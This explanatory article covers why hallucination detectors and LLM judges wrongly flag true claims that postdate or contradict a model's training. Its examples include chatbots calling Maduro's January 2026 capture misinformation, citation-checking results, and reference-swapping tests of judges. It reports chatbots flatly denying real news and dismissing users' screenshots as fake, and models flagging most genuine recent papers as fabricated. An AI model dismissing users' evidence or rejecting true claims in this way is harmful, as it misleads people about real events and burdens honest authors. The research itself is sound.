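# Hallucination detection when correct information contradicts what the model learned

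## How a true claim comes to look like a hallucination

A large language model is a program trained on a great deal of text to predict what comes next. Some of the fluent statements it produces are wrong, and researchers call these hallucinations. A hallucination detector scores or labels claims as likely to be false or unsupported, so that a person or another program can check them or hold them back. Many detectors rely partly on what a language model learned from its training data. They can therefore mark a true claim as a likely error when it is newer than that data or corrects it.

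Early on 3 January 2026, the United States struck Venezuela, and hours later Donald Trump announced that US forces had captured its president, Nicolás Maduro, and flown him out of the country (Fortune, 2026). Brian Barrett, executive editor of Wired, asked several chatbots about the news, and Gary Marcus quotes their replies in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*. ChatGPT's reply began "That didn't happen" and attributed the user's confusion to sensational headlines and social media misinformation. Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, replied that Maduro was still president as of late 2025 and that claims to the contrary "likely originate from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios". Claude and Google's chatbot answered correctly. In a Washington Post test in July 2024, described in Futurism's *Newsflash, Buddy*, ChatGPT made a similar error when it called reports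 of the shooting at a Trump rally misinformation five hours after it happened.

Observers disagree about the cause. Marcus blames the model, whose knowledge stops at the date of its training. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism objects, in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), that ChatGPT answered the same question correctly on 5 January because this time the system searched the web. Since nobody retrains a model in two days, the Tow Center locates the fault in the software that decides when to search. Both explanations are probably needed. The failure to search explains why no evidence reached the model, and old training explains why the reply was a flat denial rather than an admission of ignorance. The second explanation better fits a complaint from forum users, reported in Levante-EMV's *La IA falla con Venezuela* (2026), that ChatGPT dismissed as fake even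 the screenshots they supplied as proof. Nobody seems to have verified these reports, but if they are accurate, the model had the evidence and still relied on what it had learned earlier.

### What the weights hold, and up to when

Parametric knowledge is what a model can state from its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), without documents or search. The survey *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) contrasts it with contextual knowledge, which is the information in the prompt. The training cutoff is the date after which the model has little or no training data.

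Developers publish a knowledge cutoff as a single date, but measurements show that a model's knowledge declines more gradually. *Dated Data* (2024) used perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, and found that for a group of older models it rose on news articles from early 2020, when their web data ran out. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) tested models without access to their probabilities. It put 1,713 questions about news events of 2021–2025 to each model, had a second model grade each answer from 0 to 2 against a reference, and used an algorithm to find the dates at which the average score dropped. It found two drops for Claude Sonnet 4, whose average was 1.25 up to February 2023, 0.93 from then to December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. GPT-OSS-120B's score dropped in September 2023, ten months before the July 2024 cutoff that the paper attributes to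 OpenAI. When asked for its cutoff, the model gave September 2021. It declined only 32% of the questions about events after the drop and answered the rest, mostly wrongly.

A model can also be out of date on facts that changed before its training cutoff. Pęzik and colleagues cite earlier work showing that recent web crawls are full of old content, so a model may have seen the outdated version of a fact far more often than the current one. A published cutoff therefore doesn't reliably predict which claims a model will contradict.

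### Wrong against what?

Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, define hallucination as fluent text that is "factually inaccurate or unsupported by external evidence". These two faults can occur separately, because factuality is agreement with the world and faithfulness is agreement with a supplied source. Suppose a model summarizes a 2024 article about Venezuela and adds that US forces have since captured Maduro. The addition is factual but unfaithful to the article. A summary that describes him as still in power is faithful, but it will mislead a reader who takes it as current.

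Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, argue that every definition makes three choices, usually without stating them. The first is a reference world $W$, which fixes what counts as true. The second is a view $V$, the part of $W$ that the model can see. The third is a conflict policy $P$, which ranks sources when they disagree. Together $W$ and $P$ give a function $T_{W,P}(x,c)$ that marks each claim $c$, made in reply to an input $x$, as true, false or unknown. An output $y$ containing the set of claims $C(y)$ hallucinates if and only if

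$$\exists\, c \in C(y) : T_{W,P}(x,c) = \text{false}.$$

The sentence "An interim president governs Venezuela" was true in mid-January 2026. Folha de Pernambuco's *Ferramentas de IA falham no teste de deepfakes de Nicolás Maduro* calls Maduro the deposed president and links to a report of an interim president taking the oath. If $W$ is the world as it stood when the sentence was written, $T$ returns "true". If $W$ is a copy of Wikipedia from December 2025, $T$ returns "false" and the sentence is a hallucination. Liu and colleagues accept this consequence. Nobody can write down the whole world, so in practice an evaluator checks the sentence against a bounded, dated source. If that source is a document in the prompt, the result depends on when the document was written.

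Other definitions use the model itself as the reference. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) counts an output as a hallucination only if it is inconsistent with the training data or the input. In its example, a model with a September 2023 cutoff is asked after the Paris games for the latest Summer Olympics and answers Tokyo. The answer is out of date but does not count as a hallucination, because it matches what the model learned. Oddly, the same rule implies that a model would be hallucinating if it somehow gave the right answer unaided, against its training data. Bang and colleagues define hallucination this way for a practical reason, which is that teaching a model to abstain reduces fabrication but adds no knowledge, while giving it documents can add knowledge. *HACK* (2025) singles out the wrong answers that a model gives even though its weights hold the right one. A stale answer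 about Venezuela falls outside that group, because the weights never held the right one.

None of these definitions is wrong, but a label based on one can mislead a reader who assumes another. "Inconsistent with the training data" may accurately describe a correct update, meaning a true claim that contradicts what the model learned earlier. The false alarm happens when a user takes the label to mean "untrue".

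### Three ways in for new information

The simplest case is an event that happened after the training cutoff and that no document available to the model reports. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots over two weeks in February 2026 on 2,100 five-option questions drawn from same-day BBC News reporting in six languages. In a comparison with web search turned off, accuracy fell from 89–97% to 51–61%. Blind guessing would score 20%, so the models got some help from older knowledge and the wording of the options. Even with search on, over 70% of errors came from retrieving the wrong source or none.

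Those results also show that accepting whatever sounds new is a poor remedy. When the researchers added small false premises to the questions, models that had scored 88–96% fell to 19–70%, and the most vulnerable one answered as if the invented fact were true 64% of the time.

Retrieved text is the second way a true claim can come to look like a hallucination. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches documents and places them in the prompt before the model answers. If the text disagrees with what the model learned in training (its parametric knowledge), the result is a context-memory conflict. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) lists this as one of three kinds of conflict, a classification it takes from the survey literature. In an inter-context conflict, two passages in the prompt contradict each other. In an intra-memory conflict, the model's weights produce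 different answers when the same question is reworded.

Models' responses to context-memory conflicts vary. *MillStone* (2025) summarizes experiments with ConflictBank, a set of 533,000 claims paired with evidence, in which models were highly receptive to outside evidence but still preferred evidence that matched what they had learned. *DYNAMICQA* (2024) repeats the survey literature's account that these conflicts arise either because time has passed or because the data contains misinformation. A detector cannot determine from a conflict signal alone whether the document is newer and correct or fabricated.

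The third way is fine-tuning, which writes the new fact into the weights through further training on a smaller set of texts. One variant, synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), uses many generated documents that all treat the chosen fact as true. The old fact may remain in the weights, in which case the conflict is between two facts in the model's own memory. Bang and colleagues also cite a 2024 finding by Gekhman and others that training a model on new facts can make it hallucinate more. Fine-tuning also changes the weights that some detectors read.

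### The four cells

Whether a claim is true is a separate question from whether the model agrees with it. Here, a model "agrees" with a claim if it gives a compatible answer when asked without documents or search. The table sorts four claims about one office, as of mid-January 2026, for a model whose training data ends in September 2024 (the cutoff that CJR gives for the ChatGPT version in Wired's test).

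| | Model agrees | Model disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Claim is true | "Maduro first became president in 2013." | "An interim president governs Venezuela." |
| Claim is false | "Maduro governs Venezuela." | "Hugo Chávez governs Venezuela." |

A detector that relies only on this model's memory would pass both claims in the left column and flag both in the right. It would be correct about 2013 and Chávez, but it would also pass the outdated claim about Maduro and wrongly flag the one about the interim president. The same outdated fact in the weights causes both errors.

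A test set built from old facts contains almost no true claims that the model disagrees with, which are the claims that matter here. Its true claims come from encyclopedias and question collections that have been on the web for years, and the models under test learned from much the same text. The few that a model disagrees with are mostly obscure facts that it got wrong. A false positive rate (the share of true claims that a detector wrongly flags) computed on such a set therefore mostly measures the detector's behaviour on claims that the model already accepts.

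This problem gets worse as benchmarks age, because their stored answers go out of date. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) took the questions whose answers change over time from five popular factuality benchmarks and searched the web for current answers. As of July 2025, between 24% (Natural Questions) and 64% (BoolQ) of the stored answers to those questions were outdated. SelfAware, released in 2023, still listed China as the most populous country. On 17–24% of the time-sensitive questions, depending on the benchmark, GPT-4o-mini's answer matched the current fact but not the stored one. These figures are rough, because the search pipeline was right only about 90% of the time on a hand-checked sample. When a test set uses outdated answers, it labels a correct update as false, and a detector gets credit for flagging it.

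### Correct updates and unfamiliar truths

The right-hand column of the table applies only when the model has a contrary answer to give, and often it has none. An unfamiliar truth is a true claim that the model learned nothing for or against. For example, one of the BBC questions in Suzgun and colleagues' test was about the time and place of a Lamborghini crash in Kanpur, and a model could not have learned an earlier answer to it. By contrast, a model may have learned from thousands of pages that China's population is larger than India's.

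One rough way to tell a correct update from an unfamiliar truth is to ask the model the question repeatedly without any documents. If it keeps giving the same outdated answer, the true claim is a correct update. Scattered answers or refusals suggest an unfamiliar truth. Some claims are both. Models with a cutoff before Maduro's capture could not have learned of it, but the capture contradicted what they had all learned, which was that he was president and living in Caracas.

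Detectors may treat a correct update and an unfamiliar truth quite differently, and so may the people who label test data. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) prints instructions for a model acting as labeller. Under these instructions, a claim that explicitly contradicts the reference answer is a hallucination, but a correct detail that is merely absent from the reference is not. If the reference is outdated, the correct update is therefore labelled a hallucination and the unfamiliar truth is not. A detector that looks for uncertainty could do the reverse, because the model's answers may be consistent on China and varied on the Lamborghini.

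### Where memory enters each detector

Alansari and Luqman sort detectors into five families by technique. Sorting them by where a model's earlier learning can affect the score is more useful for explaining how a true claim comes to look like a hallucination.

- Sampling detectors, including those that compute semantic entropy (the spread of a model's answers after grouping those with the same meaning), ask a model the same question several times and treat disagreement as a warning, so memory enters through every sampled answer.
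- Context-or-memory detectors estimate from a model's internal activity whether an answer came from the prompt or from the weights, which makes memory part of the quantity they measure.
- Truthfulness probes are small classifiers that separate true from false statements by a model's internal activations, and those activations reflect what the model learned as true.
- An LLM judge is a language model that decides whether a claim is correct, and it can fall back on its own weights, as in *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?* (2025), where the prompt deliberately draws out parametric knowledge before the verdict.
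- Search-based checkers compare a claim with retrieved evidence, and memory can still enter wherever a model writes the query, picks the passages or decides whether a passage supports the claim.

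## Measuring false alarms on true but recent claims

To test whether a detector wrongly flags true claims because they are new, an experimenter needs both true and false claims from before and after the model's training cutoff. The older and newer true claims should be as similar as possible except for their dates. If the older claims are famous and the newer ones obscure, obscurity alone could explain a higher false positive rate (FPR) on the newer ones. The false claims are needed to check that the detector catches errors, since a detector that never flags anything has an FPR of zero.

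The effect of recency is then the change in FPR across the cutoff,

$$\Delta_{\text{FPR}} = \text{FPR}_{\text{after}} - \text{FPR}_{\text{before}},$$

with the change in detection rate reported next to it. Both measurements have to come from the same version of the model, with the same prompt. Abstentions need a count of their own. A detector that answers "uncertain" to half of the new true claims and accepts the other half has an FPR of zero, yet it has approved only half of what it should have approved.

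### A test built from citations

In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) ran this comparison on bibliographic references. References are useful for this because their labels stay correct over time. A paper that appeared at a 2022 conference will always have appeared there, while a claim like "Maduro is president" can become false. Checking references also has a practical use, since language models invent them and conferences have started to screen for fabrications. According to Kim and colleagues, the machine-learning conference ICLR ran an automated reference checker on its 2026 submissions, rejected papers with confirmed fabrications without further review, and reported a significant false positive rate. Kim and colleagues don't say how many of those false positives involved recent papers.

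The benchmark has 2,526 records in BibTeX, a format that lists a work's title, authors, venue, year and sometimes its DOI (a permanent identifier). Of these, 1,036 are genuine. Nearly all of these come from DBLP, a computer science bibliography, and describe papers from five machine-learning conferences in 2021–2023. The researchers confirmed each title in at least two databases. The other 1,490 records are hallucinated and fall into 14 types. Some have crude errors, such as a DOI that leads nowhere or an author called John Doe. Others pair a real title with another paper's authors, or change a word or two of the title ("Attention Is All You Want"). Most of the hallucinated records were made by altering real ones according to set rules, and 108 are fabrications found in actual documents.

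Twelve language models judged one record at a time. The prompt asked whether the title was plausible and matched known work by these authors, whether the authors and venue were real, and whether the year made sense. The model then answered valid, hallucinated or uncertain. It could not look anything up, so its parametric knowledge was the only evidence it had. (The researchers also gave some models database access, which belongs to the later discussion of search-based checking.)

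The comparison uses 513 genuine and 606 hallucinated records for the older period. For the newer period, it uses a separate supplement of 300 genuine papers from 2024–2025 and 148 hallucinated records. The supplement's genuine papers also come from DBLP and cover the same five conferences plus one more, so the true claims in the two periods are fairly well matched.

### The 2024–2025 papers

The table gives the results in percent, ordered by FPR on the newer papers. Some cutoffs are upper bounds that Kim and colleagues inferred from release dates.

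| Model | Training cutoff | FPR, 2021–23 | FPR, 2024–25 | Detection rate, 2021–23 | Detection rate, 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | ≤ Oct 2025 | 7.2 | 7.3 | 75.2 | 71.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | ≤ Aug 2025 | 12.7 | 12.0 | 78.1 | 81.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Jan 2025 | 5.0 | 25.0 | 47.6 | 62.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | Aug 2025 | 22.8 | 41.3 | 76.7 | 89.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Jan 2025 | 10.0 | 59.5 | 50.0 | 84.4 |
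| GPT-5.1 | Sep 2024 | 41.1 | 75.9 | 83.7 | 95.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | ≤ Oct 2024 | 70.2 | 75.9 | 91.1 | 98.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | ≤ Aug 2024 | 14.6 | 76.3 | 61.4 | 93.9 |
| Mistral Large | ≤ mid-2025 | 25.0 | 79.3 | 71.6 | 95.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | Jun 2025 | 53.3 | 80.9 | 86.0 | 98.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Jul 2024 | 62.3 | 85.6 | 89.6 | not measurable |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | ≤ Jun 2025 | 55.1 | 88.7 | 86.0 | 100.0 |

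Eight of the twelve models flagged between 59.5% and 88.7% of the genuine recent papers. GPT-5.1's false positive rate rose by about 35 percentage points. The usual approximation for samples of this size gives a margin of error of around 6 points on that difference, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. The two Claude models' rates barely changed, although a real rise of 3 or 4 points is possible by the same approximation.

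DeepSeek-R1's missing table entry shows why failures and abstentions need separate counts. Its API returned errors for 151 of the 448 recent records, including every hallucinated one, and the harness recorded these errors as "uncertain". Scoring them as missed fabrications would have given the model a detection rate of zero.

### Why the detection rate went up as well

The gap between the share of fabrications a model flags and the share of genuine papers it flags measures how well it can tell the two apart. A detector that flagged 75% of records at random would catch 75% of the fabrications, but it would also flag 75% of the genuine papers. Most of these models caught a larger share of fabrications on recent papers, with Llama 4 Maverick rising from 61.4% to 93.9%. But Llama's gap shrank from 46.8 percentage points to 17.6, and GPT-5.1's shrank from 42.6 to 19.9.

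By contrast, Gemini 2.5 Pro's FPR rose by 20 points and its detection rate by 15, so the gap between them only fell from 42.6 to 37.6. It flagged recent papers much more readily but kept most of its ability to tell real papers from fake ones. In principle, this is easier to repair than a loss of that ability, since someone who knows that a claim is recent could require more confidence before accepting a flag. This may not work in practice, because Kim and colleagues found that most of these models state confidences that cluster on a few values, which leaves little room to adjust the threshold.

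Some of the rise in detection may also come from an easier mix of fabrications. The easiest kinds make up 39% of the hallucinated records in the supplement and only 24% in the older set. This inflates the newer detection rates but doesn't affect the FPR, which depends only on the genuine papers.

### What a flag is worth

A conference organiser needs to know how many flagged references are really fabricated. That share is the precision, and it depends on how common fabrications are. If $\pi$ is the share of fabricated references and DR the detection rate, then

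$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{DR}\cdot\pi}{\text{DR}\cdot\pi + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\pi)}.$$

If 200 of 10,000 references (2%) were fabricated, GPT-5.1 would catch about 167 of them on older papers and wrongly flag about 4,028 of the 9,800 genuine ones. Its precision would be 167 out of 4,195, or 4%. On recent papers it would catch about 192 and wrongly flag about 7,438, for a precision of 2.5%. Even if it caught all 200 with the same number of false alarms, its precision would be only 2.6%. Flagging every reference would give 2%.

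The same formula in terms of odds makes the effect of recency plainer:

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{\text{DR}}{\text{FPR}}.$$

A flag multiplies the prior odds of fabrication by the detection rate divided by the false positive rate (DR/FPR). For GPT-5.1, that factor is 2.04 on the older papers and 1.26 on the recent ones. At a 2% base rate of fabrication, the factor must be 49 for half of all flags to be right. Even a detector that catches every fabrication reaches 49 only if its FPR is about 2% or lower. None of the twelve models came near 49 in either period.

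For accepted papers, 2% is probably too high. Kim and colleagues cite an audit by the company GPTZero that found fabricated citations in 53 of the 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, another machine-learning conference. That is about 1% of papers, and a typical paper has dozens of references, so the share of fabricated references must be much lower. Rejected submissions may well contain more. If 0.5% of references are fabricated, GPT-5.1's precision on the older papers is only about 1%.

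False alarms also burden honest authors. If an author submitted forty genuine references, half of them from 2024–2025, GPT-5.1 would flag about 23 of them.

### Is the cutoff responsible?

The newer papers differ from the older ones in more than their dates relative to a cutoff. For example, they have had less time to gather citations and so appear in fewer other texts. A comparison of two OpenAI models gives the best evidence that training data matters. GPT-5.4's declared cutoff is eleven months later than GPT-5.1's. Kim and colleagues gave both models the same 448 recent records and split the results by year. GPT-5.1's FPR was 41.1% on the 2021–2023 papers, 56.2% on those from 2024 and 99.3% on those from 2025. GPT-5.4's was 22.8%, 28.0% and 56.8%. Both models got worse as the papers got newer, but GPT-5.4's FPR rose less. On 2025 papers it was 34 points above its 2021–2023 rate, compared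 with 58 points for GPT-5.1. The two models surely differ in other ways too, so this evidence is only suggestive.

The rise in false alarms is gradual and doesn't closely match the models' published cutoff dates. Kim and colleagues treat the 2024 papers as later than GPT-5.1's cutoff of September 2024, but four of the six conferences in the supplement had met by then. GPT-5.4 flagged more than half of the 2025 papers, although several of that year's conferences took place before its cutoff. Qwen3-235B, whose declared cutoff is June 2025, flagged 80.9% of the recent papers.

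A better test would sort claims by the model's actual knowledge cutoff, which LLMLagBench estimates. To build its news questions, Pęzik and colleagues sampled about 80,000 news items and grouped them by topic within each day. They had a model draft about 8,400 questions from stories covered by about ten outlets on average. They then read every question and kept only those whose answers nobody could have predicted, which ruled out, for example, a question about which day Cinco de Mayo fell on in 2021. That left about seven questions a week, enough to locate when a model's scores drop. On a sample of 500, the grading model's scores agreed well with those of two human annotators (Cohen's kappa was 0.81 and 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

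The algorithm that finds the drops, called PELT, cuts the sequence of scores into segments with different averages. In its usual form for a shift in the average, it chooses the number of cuts $m$ and their positions $t_1,\dots,t_m$ to minimise

$$\sum_{i=0}^{m}\;\sum_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}} (s_j-\bar{s}_i)^2 + \beta m,$$

where $s_j$ is the score on question $j$, $\bar{s}_i$ is the average within segment $i$, and $t_0$ and $t_{m+1}$ mark the start and end of the sequence. The penalty $\beta$ stops it from adding a cut unless the fit improves enough to pay for it. Nobody has to tell it how many cutoffs to look for, which matters because several models had two.

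A low score can mean that a model never learned the news or that its developer trained it to decline, so Pęzik and colleagues track refusals separately. Grok-4's score was steady at around 1.7 out of 2 until late 2024 and then fell, while its refusals rose from 6.5% to 77%. The drop matches the November 2024 cutoff that its developer, xAI, declares, although Grok-4's answer when asked for its cutoff was November 2023. Scores for Google's Gemma 3 models also fell, but the larger model refused 46% of the later questions and the smaller one only 13%.

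Both studies tested Gemini 2.5 Flash. Google lists its knowledge cutoff as January 2025, but LLMLagBench found that its performance on news questions dropped at March 2024 and again at June 2024. If the earlier dates are right, many more of the citation supplement's papers were new to the model than the published cutoff implies, which would help explain its false positive rate of 59.5%. The earlier dates are uncertain because the model refused to answer 99% of the questions about news after June 2024 and may have known some of the answers.

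### The two models that held steady

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 have the latest cutoffs of the twelve models, so they may have seen the 2024–2025 papers or the DBLP records during training. If so, their low FPR doesn't measure how they treat claims that are new to them.

Kim and colleagues tested this with a recall probe. They gave each model only the titles and years of 150 real papers from 2024–2025 and asked for the authors and venue. A paper counted as recalled if at least half of the distinct last names across the predicted and true author lists appeared on both. They also ran the ordinary check on the same papers.

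- GPT-5.1 recalled none of the papers and flagged 92% of them.
- Sonnet 4.6 recalled 10%. It accepted 87% of the papers it recalled and 50% of those it did not.
- Opus 4.7 recalled 29%. It accepted 91% of the papers it recalled and 84% of those it did not.

The paper concludes that Opus's low FPR is largely due to good calibration, meaning that Opus does not assume a paper is fake because it doesn't know it. This conclusion is reasonable but not secure. Opus may recognise a title without being able to list its authors, since recognition is easier than recall. Opus was not simply accepting everything, which would also produce a high acceptance rate, because it caught 71.6% of the fabrications in the larger supplement.

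The probe also shows that an FPR can understate how often a model fails to approve real papers. Sonnet flagged 24% of the 150 papers, all of which were real, and answered "uncertain" on another 23%, so it approved only about half.

Papers from 2026 would be a stronger test, since none of the models could have seen them. An early probe had just 60 records, only 15 of which were genuine papers from 2026. Kim and colleagues report that the models with the lowest FPR on old papers had the largest relative increases on the new ones, with a correlation of −0.82. This correlation is less informative than it looks, because a model that flags 70% of genuine papers cannot flag 1.5 times as many, while one that flags 10% can increase tenfold. A negative correlation would therefore be expected if every model ended up flagging nearly all the new papers.

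Eleven of the models also judged a set of biomedical papers dated 2026, and eight flagged every genuine paper. Sonnet flagged 95.7% and Opus 94.8%, so the two Claude models' low rates on 2024–2025 papers did not carry over to papers from the year in which people were using them. They flagged only 9.9% and 12.5% of 152 biomedical papers from 2021–2023, so the subject was not the problem. In 89% of the false alarms on the 2026 set, the models gave the date as their reason, objecting for instance that 2026 had not arrived yet. The prompt asked whether the year made sense but did not state the current date. Adding the date is an obvious thing to try.

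Results from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, another model with a late cutoff, suggest that the resistance isn't limited to one company's models. Its FPR was 36% on 300 of the recent records, compared with 93% for GPT-5.1 and 29% for Sonnet on the same records. Nobody ran the recall probe on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so memory could still explain its result.

### Changing models and changing prompts

Sonnet's FPR of 29% in that comparison is well above the 12.0% in the table. The runs differed in both the subset of papers and the date, and companies can change the system they serve under a model's name. Kim and colleagues tested the two Claude models on the 2021–2023 records in May 2026 and again in September, with identical prompts and settings. Opus's FPR rose from 7.2% to 15.4% and Sonnet's from 12.7% to 16.1%. Both models also caught many more fabrications in September. Comparing September's figures for old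 papers with May's figures for new ones would make these models appear to do better on papers after the cutoff, by 8 points for Opus and 4 for Sonnet, so the table above uses only May's figures for them.

The prompt's wording matters at least as much. In a test of four prompt versions on 150 older records, GPT-5.1's FPR ranged from 58.0% with the standard wording to 21.2% with a terse one. Deleting only the list of 14 ways a citation can be fake lowered it to 42.0%, so the list itself may make the model more suspicious. Sonnet's FPR fell from 12.1% to 1.5% when the prompt invited it to say it was unsure. Across models, changing the wording could move the FPR by 10 to 37 points, though their ranking stayed nearly the same.

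GPT-5.1's 75.9% is therefore a fact about one prompt as much as about the model. The increase from 41.1% is safer, since the prompt was the same for both periods, but the four-way comparison covered only older papers and can't tell us whether the increase would be as large under the terse prompt. (A reminder about the training cutoff does change the result on recent papers, mainly by making models abstain, and a later section takes it up.)

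### When the answer key is wrong

All of these rates depend on the labels being correct. Kim and colleagues audited their labels and found 27 real papers marked as hallucinated among the older records. Sonnet had flagged 19 of them. Correcting the labels turned those 19 from successful detections into false alarms, which by rough arithmetic raises Sonnet's FPR from 13% to 16%.

Checking the labels with language models might not have caught the mistakes. In a separate test, three models labelled 80 real-world fabrications and 52 real papers whose wrong labels an audit had corrected. Their majority vote was right on 97.5% of the fabrications but only 33% of the real papers. The labelling model and the model under test misclassify the same true claims as false, so false alarms are counted as correct detections.

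Outdated reference answers would have the same effect on a test of facts that change. Suppose a set has 100 true claims, 20 of which are correct updates, and a detector flags 4 of the 80 ordinary claims and 18 of the 20 updates. Its real FPR is 22%. If the answer key predates the updates, those 20 claims are labeled false. The measured FPR drops to 4 out of 80, or 5%, and the 18 false alarms count as correct detections, which raises the detection rate. Jiang, Chang and colleagues found many outdated answers in popular benchmarks, so the problem is unlikely to be small for questions whose answers change.

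The usual ways of producing labels offer little protection. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* lists the rules behind several well-known detection papers. Most mark an answer as correct if it shares enough words with the reference, or is close enough to it in meaning. "India" shares nothing with "China", so a reference from when China was the most populous country turns the right answer into a hallucination. The paper separates two standards for an answer $a$ with claims $c$ and a reference $R$:

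$$y_{\text{faith}} = 1 \iff \exists c : R \not\models c$$

$$y_{\text{fact}} = 1 \iff \exists c : R \models \neg c \;\lor\; \big(\text{verifiable}(c) \land \neg\text{true}(c)\big)$$

The first standard calls an answer a hallucination if the reference doesn't support every part of it. The second does so only if the answer contradicts the reference or includes a specific detail that is false. On 900 answers with human labels, language models that applied the first standard tended to mark correct answers as hallucinations. For most combinations of models, judgments from a prompt based on the second standard matched the human labels better. The second standard still marks a correct, newer answer as a hallucination when it contradicts an outdated reference. The human annotators also compared each answer with the reference first, and consulted outside sources only if that didn't settle the matter.

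### From citations to news

Most of the genuine papers in the citation test are unfamiliar truths. A paper from 2025 contradicts nothing that GPT-5.1 learned, so the 75.9% mostly measures how readily the model treats an unknown claim as false. However, a model may remember a preprint under a slightly different title or list of authors, and Kim and colleagues suggest that such mismatches cause some of the false alarms. The papers dated 2026 also contradicted the models' assumption about what year it was, and this produced the highest false alarm rates. Because the test does not count unfamiliar truths and correct updates separately, its main result is not an FPR for claims like "an interim president governs Venezuela".

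Language models are known to invent references, and a model that has learned this may be more likely to flag a strange reference as false than a strange news item. Neither LLMLagBench nor the BBC test by Suzgun and colleagues can settle whether this happens, because both score models' own answers rather than their judgments of other people's claims.

LLMLagBench has most of what such a test needs. Each question comes with a date and a reference answer. Combining the question with its reference answer gives a true claim, and substituting another answer of the same kind gives a false one. For each model, the experimenter would split the claims at the date when its score actually dropped. Questioning the model repeatedly without documents would then sort the true claims into correct updates and unfamiliar truths, so the FPR could be measured separately for each group.

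## Language-model judges that disbelieve the reference they are given

Grading thousands of free-text answers by hand is slow, so researchers usually use an LLM judge and often give it a reference answer. Several widely used judges reject answers that agree with the reference when the reference contradicts what they learned in training. Providing a reference therefore doesn't reliably prevent false alarms like those that models raised over recent citations, even though the judge only has to compare two texts and doesn't need to know the fact.

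### Grading with and without a reference

*The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) prints two judge prompts, one without a reference and one with. With the first, the judge rates from 1 to 5 how truthful an answer is, and its only standard is its own belief, meaning the answer it would give to the question unaided. With the second, the judge receives a reference "known to be correct" and rates how consistent the answer is with it. Belief still has legitimate uses when comparing the two texts, such as recognising that two names refer to the same person, but it can also lead the judge to doubt the reference.

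Prompts differ in how much they let the judge overrule the reference. The prompt in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) ranks the reference first, a note assembled from Wikipedia second and the judge's own knowledge last. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) tells the judge to ignore its own knowledge, and in an audit of 100 answers, humans disagreed with the judge's verdicts less than 6% of the time. Such audits are weak evidence that the instruction works, because the judge's own knowledge probably agrees with the reference on most ordinary quiz questions.

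Judges can override the reference even in ordinary grading. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) reports a check of 30 verdicts by Gemini 2.5 Flash that found one error, in which the judge relied on its own knowledge instead of the reference to accept an answer. The question was ambiguous and the answer fitted the more obvious reading, so the researchers found it hard to fault.

### Judges that have only their own knowledge

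A judge without a reference does worst on the questions it cannot answer itself. For *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had financial professionals write 160 questions with reference answers, and added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an existing benchmark. Experts then marked 1,200 answers from six models as correct or incorrect, and five of those models also served as judges. When GPT-4o graded single answers without a reference, its agreement with the experts (Cohen's kappa) was 0.46 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.16 on the rest. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 0.61 and 0.13.

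On the same hard questions, GPT-4o's kappa rose to 0.81 when it had the experts' reference. Nearly all the answers to a hard question being wrong can lower kappa, but that doesn't explain the lower kappa without this reference. A reference that GPT-4o had written itself gave a kappa of only 0.13, so the improvement depended on the reference being correct.

*Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) likewise found that models that had answered a question wrongly could still grade answers to it accurately once they had a reference. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), eleven open models agreed with one another more often when given a reference (81.4%, compared with 76.6% without one). References work best when a question has one right answer. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) found that references helped on such questions. On news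 summaries, where many different texts are acceptable, they found that adding a correct reference summary undid most of the benefit of showing the judge the article.

When the correct answer is an update to what the judge learned, the judge's own answer is out of date, so without a reference it is grading a question it would get wrong. It is less clear whether it is more likely to accept wrong answers or reject correct ones. Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, tested judges in three languages and found that they tended to accept wrong answers. Adding a reference flipped as many as 85% of the verdicts in some settings, mostly toward human judgments. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), twelve judges rating answers in isolation gave scores clustered near the top of the scale.

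This generosity contrasts with the citation test, where most models flagged most of the genuine recent papers. The prompts may explain part of the difference, since asking for a quality rating may favor fluent text. Neither result gives an FPR for correct updates. *RealFactBench* (2025) comes a little closer, reporting that GPT-4o's unaided accuracy was 70.07% on claims from before 2024 and 48.74% on the newest ones. But the two groups contain different claims, and accuracy doesn't separate true claims rejected from false claims accepted.

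### Swapping the reference

A reference makes up for facts a judge never learned, but the judge may disregard a reference that contradicts what it did learn. The swapped-reference study (2026) tested this by replacing correct references with wrong ones. A judge that follows its instructions should grade against whatever reference it receives, so the swap should not change its accuracy.

The questions came from four datasets. The researchers sampled 1,000 each from NQ-Open (questions people typed into a search engine), PopQA (questions about entities of varying fame) and SciQ (science exam questions). They took another 452 from the August 2025 version of FreshQA, which labels each question by how quickly its answer changes. They made two kinds of swap:

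- A random swap puts in an unrelated answer. For the question of who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*, the reference "Shere Khan" became "Bing Russell", an actor.
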